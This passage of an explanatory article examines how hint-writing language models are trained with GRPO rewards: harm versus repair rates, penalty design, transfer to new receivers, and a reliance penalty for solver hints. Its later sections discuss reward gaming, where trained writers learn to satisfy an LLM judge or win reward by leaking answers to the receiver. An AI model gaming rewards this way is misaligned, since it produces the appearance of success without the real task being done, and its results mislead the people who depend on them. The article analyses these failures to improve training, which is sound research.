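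Shang and colleagues' results also give a reason to test skills before adding them. Removing the harmful skills afterwards reversed only 17% of the drop in success. The agent had written later skills with the harmful ones in its prompt, and had copied mistakes from them into some of the new skills. Deleting the original skills leaves the later ones in place, and most skill libraries do not record which skills were in the prompt when the agent wrote a new one.

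The main obstacle to testing is the number of agent runs it requires. One comparison on 14 tasks can take 28 runs, and Shang and colleagues' second stage repeats each measurement three times. *EvoGuard* (2026) points out that if an agent updates its skills after every task, checking an update can't take far more computation than the task itself. The paper proposes running these comparisons once, before the agent goes into use, and training a selector on the results. After each task, the selector chooses between the old and new versions of a skill by reading their text, without further agent runs. However, the selector is only as reliable as the comparisons it was trained on, and a new receiver could make those comparisons out of date.

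## Rewarding the hint writer for its effect on the receiver

Developers can use test results to reject bad hints and also to train the hint writer to produce fewer of them. In training, the writer earns a reward that depends on how the receiver answers. The definition of that reward determines how much weight to give hints that turn correct answers wrong, compared with hints that turn wrong answers correct.

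### The training loop

Asawa and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both train their writers with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. One round works like this:

1. The writer produces several different hints for the same question, usually eight.
2. The receiver answers the question once with each hint.
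3. A program scores the answers, and each hint's reward is the score of the answer it led to.
4. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the group. It adjusts the writer's weights to make the better hints more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the hint's advantage, which most versions of GRPO define as

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

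Suppose two of eight hints lead the receiver to a right answer and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two good hints each have an advantage of +1.73 and the others each have −0.58. The receiver's weights don't change.

If all eight hints earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the writer learns nothing from the question. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance of avoiding this. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts has mixed results with probability

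1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For eight attempts, this is 99% when p is 50%, but only 8% when p is 1%. Questions that the receiver almost never solves are therefore mostly wasted. Asawa and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash try each of their 100 software training issues five times without advice and dropped those it never solved, which left 56.

The writer can also learn only from hints it happens to produce. For advice on book and film reviews, Asawa and colleagues normally told the writer to think about review length. After five passes through the training data, the average reward was 0.94 out of 1. Without that instruction it was 0.75, and the writer needed 20 passes to catch up.

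### Rewarding only the final result

The simplest reward is the receiver's final score. For the tax problems, Asawa and colleagues gave the writer 1 if the revised calculation was right and 0 if it was wrong. They trained the writer for 40 passes through 75 problems. The table compares the receivers working alone, with hints from the untrained writer, and with hints from the trained writer.

| Task and receiver | No advice | Untrained writer | Trained writer |
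|---|---|---|---|
| Tax problems solved, GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| Software issues resolved, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Steps per software issue, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| Kalamang translation score, GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |

Training the hint writer turned a 12.8-point loss on the tax problems into a 12.0-point gain. That gain is about three problems out of 25, so its size is uncertain, but the same reward removed the loss on software issues and produced a large gain in translation.

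Asawa and colleagues do not report separate repair and harm rates, so these results do not show how many right answers the trained writer still spoils. GPT-4.1 mini gets 35.2% of the tax problems wrong without advice and 23.2% wrong with it. The advice may have repaired about a third of the errors and spoiled no right answers, or it may have repaired every error and spoiled 36% of the right answers. Accuracy is 76.8% in both cases, so a reward for the final result would be the same.

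The reward for software issues also counted speed. An unresolved issue earned 0, and a resolved one earned

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40

so a fix in 20 steps was worth 0.75 and a fix in 10 steps 0.875. Success matters far more than speed in this formula, but it does allow some trading. Advice that cut every successful run from 20 steps to 10 would still break even if it made the agent fail 14% of the issues it used to resolve. The writer did not end up making such a trade on the test issues, where the resolve rate returned to its original level. Someone who cannot accept any lost fixes would need a smaller bonus for speed.

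When a developer has the receiver's weights, training the receiver directly works better than training another model to advise it. Asawa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Kalamang translation, which raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4. Training a three-billion-parameter model to advise the unchanged Qwen2.5-7B instead raised the score to 39.0, about 70% of the gain. Both scores were still rising when training stopped.

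### Using the trained writer with other receivers

Asawa and colleagues also gave the trained writers' advice to models that had played no part in the training.

| Receiver in training | New receiver | Measure | No advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.2 | Tax problems solved | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | Steps per software issue | 31.7 | 26.3 |
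| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Steps per software issue | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Kalamang translation score | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Kalamang translation score | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Reward for review length | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The faster software runs did not come with a lower resolve rate. GPT-5 resolved 79.6% of the issues with advice and 78.4% without.

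The tax result limits the possible harm more tightly for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.2 got 14.4% of the problems wrong with advice, so the advice can have turned at most 21% of its right answers wrong and must have corrected at least 56% of its wrong ones. In translation, GPT-5 gained little because it already knew most of what the writer had learned, and its score was already close to a human expert's 51.6.

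Asawa and colleagues expect a writer to help its training receiver most, because the advice adapts to that model. In the tax results, however, GPT-5.2 gained 18.4 points and the training receiver, GPT-4.1 mini, gained 12.0. The test had only 25 problems, which is too few to conclude much from the difference.

They found no measurable loss when a writer trained for one task advised on another. The hardest test used the writer trained on the style of worked solutions, such as whether to include questions for the reader. Its reward did not depend on whether the mathematics was right, so it could have learned to sacrifice correctness for style.

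### Naming harm in the reward

Hou and colleagues wanted the reward to discourage harm explicitly, so they scored each of the four outcomes separately.

| Receiver without the hint | Receiver with the hint | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Repair | +1 |
| Right | Right | No-op | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Harm | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Unrepaired | −0.5 |

The hint writer first learned to imitate hints that had passed the search loop described in the previous section, and then went through 300 GRPO updates. For each question, it wrote eight hints, and all three receivers (Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5 Nano) answered the question with each hint. A hint's reward was the average of its three scores. A penalty kept the writer close to its imitation-trained version.

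Hou and colleagues give two reasons for averaging over three receivers. First, three answers are a less noisy measure of a hint's quality than one. Second, a writer trained with a single receiver might learn phrases that sway only that model, whereas a hint must work on all three to earn the full reward. They credit this with the writer's success on receivers it had never encountered. But they did not train a writer on one receiver for comparison, and the hint writers that Asawa and colleagues trained with only one receiver transferred well.

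Because of the averaging, a given hint gets the same reward whichever receiver's name the writer reads with the question. The writer therefore has no incentive at this stage to tailor hints to the receiver, so any tailoring must come from the imitation stage.

The choice of training questions also affects harm. All three receivers already answered about 71% of the training questions correctly. Leaving those questions out would have removed most of the writer's chances to learn when a hint does damage, but using all of them would have left too few errors to correct. Hou and colleagues tried making them 30%, 40%, 50% and 70% of the training set, and settled on 50%.

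Many groups of hints for these questions can still be useful for training the writer. If harms occurred evenly and independently at the rates measured after the imitation stage, about three quarters of groups would include at least one spoiled answer among the 24. Harms probably cluster on certain questions, so the real share would be lower.

### How much reinforcement learning reduced harm

Hou and colleagues compared the hint writer before and after the GRPO stage on the same 1,145 test questions. The counts here come from the percentages they report.

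| Receiver | Measure | Untrained writer | After imitation | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Harm rate | 5.58% (50) | 8.04% (72) | 6.03% (54) |
| | Repair rate | 25.70% (64) | 50.20% (125) | 49.40% (123) |
| | Accuracy | 79.48% | 82.88% | 84.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harm rate | 4.43% (42) | 4.11% (39) | 3.48% (33) |
| | Repair rate | 29.08% (57) | 60.20% (118) | 61.73% (121) |
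| | Accuracy | 84.19% | 89.78% | 90.57% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Harm rate | 5.18% (50) | 4.35% (42) | 4.04% (39) |
| | Repair rate | 26.87% (48) | 40.78% (73) | 45.81% (82) |
| | Accuracy | 84.19% | 87.07% | 88.12% |

The hints did less harm to all three receivers, but the reduction was sizeable only for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which lost 18 fewer right answers. The other two lost six and three fewer, differences small enough to be due to chance.

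For Haiku, GRPO mostly undid damage from the imitation stage. Imitating successful hints doubled the repair rate but also raised the harm rate from 5.58% to 8.04%. Hou and colleagues suggest that imitation taught the writer how to fix errors but not when to leave the receiver alone, because every hint it imitated had led to a right answer. GRPO then lowered the harm rate almost to its original level while keeping nearly all the repairs.

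They attribute the gain in accuracy mainly to hints spoiling fewer right answers. This holds across the three receivers combined, where it accounts for 27 of the 37 extra right answers, but not for GPT-5 Nano, where nine of the 12 come from hints correcting wrong answers.

### Whether the size of the penalties matters

The hint writer loses 0.5 points when its hint leaves a wrong answer wrong, and 1 point when its hint turns a right answer wrong. Hou and colleagues explain that some questions are so hard that almost every hint fails. If the writer lost a full point for each failure, they argue, it would get a strong negative signal on these questions and respond with more assertive hints, which occasionally work. It would then use the same assertive style on easier questions and turn right answers wrong there.

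GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each hint's reward. When all eight hints fail, they all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the strong negative signal disappears, whether the penalty for failure is 0.5 or 1.

The penalties can also matter in other ways, depending on the version of GRPO. Hou and colleagues write that they compared each hint's reward with its group's average, and they cite the paper that introduced GRPO. They do not state whether they also divided by the standard deviation. The following analysis covers both versions and is not a result from their experiments.

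With a single receiver, dividing by the standard deviation removes any effect of the chosen reward values. If the receiver gets a question wrong without a hint, the only possible outcomes are repair and unrepaired. If two of eight hints repair the answer, the rewards are +1 twice and −0.5 six times. Their average is −0.125 and their standard deviation is 0.65, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. If the reward for a failure were −1 instead, the average would be −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, but the advantages would be the same. They were also the same in the first example, where the reward was 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The same thing happens when the receiver starts out right, because the only possible outcomes are then no-op and harm.

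With three receivers, the values matter when some start out right and others wrong. Suppose Haiku gets a question wrong without a hint, and Flash Lite and Nano get it right. For simplicity, the table uses a group of four hints. It shows each hint's advantage under three possible scores for an unrepaired answer.

| Hint | Haiku | Flash Lite | Nano | Unrepaired = −1 | Unrepaired = −0.5 | Unrepaired = 0 |
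|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repaired | Still right | Still right | +1.34 | +1.39 | +1.41 |
| B | Repaired | Spoiled | Still right | +0.45 | +0.28 | 0 |
| C | Still wrong | Still right | Still right | −0.45 | −0.28 | 0 |
| D | Still wrong | Spoiled | Still right | −1.34 | −1.39 | −1.41 |

Hints B and C both leave two of the three receivers with a right answer. Hint C changes no answers, while B repairs one and spoils another. With a score of −0.5, GRPO makes B more likely and C less likely, so it trains the writer to repair one answer even when that spoils another. A score of −1 would strengthen this effect, and a score of 0 would remove it.

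Turning a wrong answer into a right one raises the score from −0.5 to +1, a gain of 1.5, while keeping a right answer from becoming wrong raises it from −1 to 0, a gain of 1. So although this reward explicitly penalizes harm, it gives harm less weight relative to repair than a plain reward for the three receivers' average accuracy would. To make harm count for more than repair, Hou and colleagues would have had to set its penalty above 1.5 or give unrepaired answers a positive score.

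Choosing −0.5 instead of −1 still pushes in the direction Hou and colleagues wanted, because it reduces the weight of a repair from twice that of a harm to one and a half times. This also holds without division by the standard deviation, in which case the values matter even for a single receiver. With division, the values matter only on questions where the receivers start out differently, which excludes at least half of the training questions because all three receivers already answered them correctly. This may be why they found in a small trial that values near −0.5 gave similar harm rates.

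Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens their argument that averaging reduces noise. Suppose all three receivers start out right and stay right with all eight hints, except that one of the 24 answers flips by chance. The hint behind that answer gets a reward of −1/3 and the other seven get 0, so its advantage is −2.65. With one receiver, its reward would be −1, but its advantage would be the same. If GRPO only subtracts the average, using three receivers does reduce the effect of such a flip to a third of what it would be with one.

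Hou and colleagues' comparison is therefore good evidence that training on measured outcomes can reduce harm, but not that their particular penalties help. Researchers could test the penalties by training one hint writer with the four scores and another with a reward for accuracy alone, then comparing their harm rates.

### Hints that a solver will later have to do without

Some developers give a model hints only during training. The model does not have the hints afterward, so a good hint has to teach it something it can use without them.

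When GRPO trains a model (here called the solver) on mathematics problems, the solver learns nothing from a problem it fails on all eight attempts. A hint can produce a few successes to learn from. In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) add a hint written by GPT-4o only when every unaided attempt has failed. Liao and colleagues have the solver write its own hints from a reference solution.

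In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a separate hint writer alongside the solver, a method they call HiLL. When the solver fails a problem eight times, the writer receives the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The solver tries eight more times with each hint. It then learns from its attempts with the best hint, while the writer learns from the rewards for all four hints.

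A hint could produce successes just by doing the hard part. If the solver failed to simplify an expression, a hint to try factoring leaves it some work, but a hint that gives the factors does not. To tell these apart, Xia and colleagues measure hint reliance, written ρ (the Greek letter rho). For each correct solution that the solver writes with the hint, they calculate

log(probability of writing this solution with the hint) − log(probability of writing it without the hint)

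and ρ is the average over those solutions. If the solver would have been just as likely to write them without the hint, ρ is zero. The more they depend on the hint, the larger it is.

Xia and colleagues prove that

p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ)

Here p_h is the solver's chance of success with the hint, p is its chance without the hint, and exp(−ρ) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power −ρ. If the solver succeeds 80% of the time with a hint and ρ is 1, then p is at least 0.8 × 0.37, or 0.29. If ρ is 3, this minimum falls to 0.04.

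The proof splits ρ into two parts:

ρ = log(p_h/p) + D

The first part measures how much the hint raises the chance of success. The second, D, measures how much the hint changes which correct solutions the solver writes. Because D is never negative, ρ ≥ log(p_h/p), which rearranges into the bound. In the example with ρ = 1, p is 0.29 if D is zero and 0.49 if D is 0.5.

A solver with a 29% chance of success would fail eight times in a row only 6% of the time, so few problems that reach HiLL's hint writer look like the example. If the solver's chance is instead 2% and a hint raises it to 50%, ρ must be at least log(25), or about 3.2. On a hard problem, every hint that helps a lot has high reliance, so the writer can only look for the ones that keep it as low as possible. Experiments are needed to test whether low reliance leads to better learning, because the bound describes only what the solver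 can do now.

The writer's reward multiplies two numbers. One is the chance that a group of eight attempts has mixed results, using the formula from the start of this section with the success rate measured with the hint. The other shrinks as reliance grows:

reward = (1 − p_h^8 − (1 − p_h)^8) × exp(−ρ/T)

T controls how strict the penalty is, and Xia and colleagues set it to 0.3. They count negative reliance as zero. A hint that breaks the required format, is too long, or leaks the answer or a key step receives −0.2.

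In practice they also divide each solution's reliance by its length in tokens, so that long solutions are not penalized for their length. The proven bound does not apply to this version. A reliance of 0.1 per token reduces the reward by only 28%, but over a 500-token solution it totals 50, and at that level the bound guarantees essentially nothing.

Xia and colleagues trained two solvers and tested them without hints on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of other questions. The table gives average accuracy.

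| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, maths | Llama-3.2-3B, other | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 22.5% | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 33.1% | 41.1% | 47.4% |
| Liao and colleagues' self-written hints | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 34.5% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 51.0% |

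The last two rows are the best test of the reliance penalty, which added between 0.8 and 1.8 points. Reliance rose steadily during training without the penalty and stayed low with it. The gains are consistent but modest, and the paper reports no repeated training runs to show how much these averages vary by chance. HiLL also needs much more computation. Each training step took 3.8 times as long as ordinary GRPO for the Llama solver and 2.6 times for the Qwen solver.

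The penalty also changed how the writer phrased its hints. For a problem about the path of an intersection point, the writer trained without the penalty used 108 words to define coordinates and set up equations. HiLL's writer used 18 words to suggest introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. The solver succeeded 38% of the time with the long hint and 13% with the short one. Reliance also rose when the prompt announced that a hint followed, because the solver then tended to begin with phrases such as "Given the hint", which it would be unlikely to write without one.

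Nath and colleagues address the same problem by adjusting the solver's training instead of the hints. They weight each token of a hinted solution by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with the hint, so the parts that depended on the hint count for less.

Reliance measures how well success with hints carries over to work without them. It does not measure whether a hint is misleading, because it considers only correct solutions. HiLL also uses hints only on problems the solver has just failed eight times, so a misleading hint has hardly any right answers to spoil. The reward also favours mixed results over complete success. A hint that leaves seven of eight attempts wrong can earn up to 0.66, while one that makes all eight right earns nothing. That is reasonable for training a solver, but a writer trained this way could write poor hints for a receiver that needs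 the right answer immediately.

### Answers that nobody can check

All of these rewards depend on scoring the receiver's answer. Hou and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, and they note that free-form answers would need a different signal and a different check for leaks. Asawa and colleagues trained on some tasks without a single right answer, using another model as the judge. In one task, GPT-5 mini judged whether a review suited a given reading level, and it approved 99.6% of the reviews produced after training. The reward came from the same kind of judgement, so this figure measures how well the writer learned to satisfy the judge, and readers at that level might disagree with it. If a judge tends to approve confident but wrong answers, training will teach the writer to produce them.

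Even a perfect score for each answer reflects only how hints affect the receivers and questions used in training. The trained writers often helped new receivers, but the reward contained no information about what would mislead those receivers. Hints from Hou and colleagues' writer still made 16% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's right answers about film stills wrong, although Haiku was one of the writer's training receivers.

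### Hints that win by giving the answer

If the hint writer is rewarded when the receiver succeeds, it can also earn that reward by doing the task for the receiver. Asawa and colleagues did not restrict what their writers could include. For a reader who wanted ten-word reviews, the trained writer recommended eight to ten words and gave a complete 11-word review of *Frankenstein* as an example. A receiver that copied this example would earn a reward of 0.91 without writing anything of its own.

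Such copying does no harm when the hint writer's answer is good. But neither Asawa and colleagues' hint writer nor Hou and colleagues' sees the right answer, so on harder tasks each can only pass on a guess. Hou and colleagues' four scores include no penalty for this. Their audit, described in the previous section, found no sign that the trained writer's hints gave away answers, but this may be due to the imitation stage, where an editor had already removed such hints.

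HiLL's writer sees the reference solution, and the penalty for leaks did not catch every leak. Xia and colleagues print a hint for a problem that asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The answer is exactly 25. The hint points to a triangle with sides of 14, 12 and 10 and describes the result as "just above 25", which gives away almost the whole answer and is also slightly wrong. The paper presents it as an example of a conceptual hint, and the solver succeeded with it only 13% of the time.

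The reliance penalty is a weak defence against leaks of this kind, because a leaked number may affect only a few tokens of a long solution. Suppose a hint raises the probability of the final number from 1% to 90% and changes nothing else. This adds 4.5 to the solution's reliance, or 0.009 per token in a 500-token solution, which lowers the hint's reward by only 3%.
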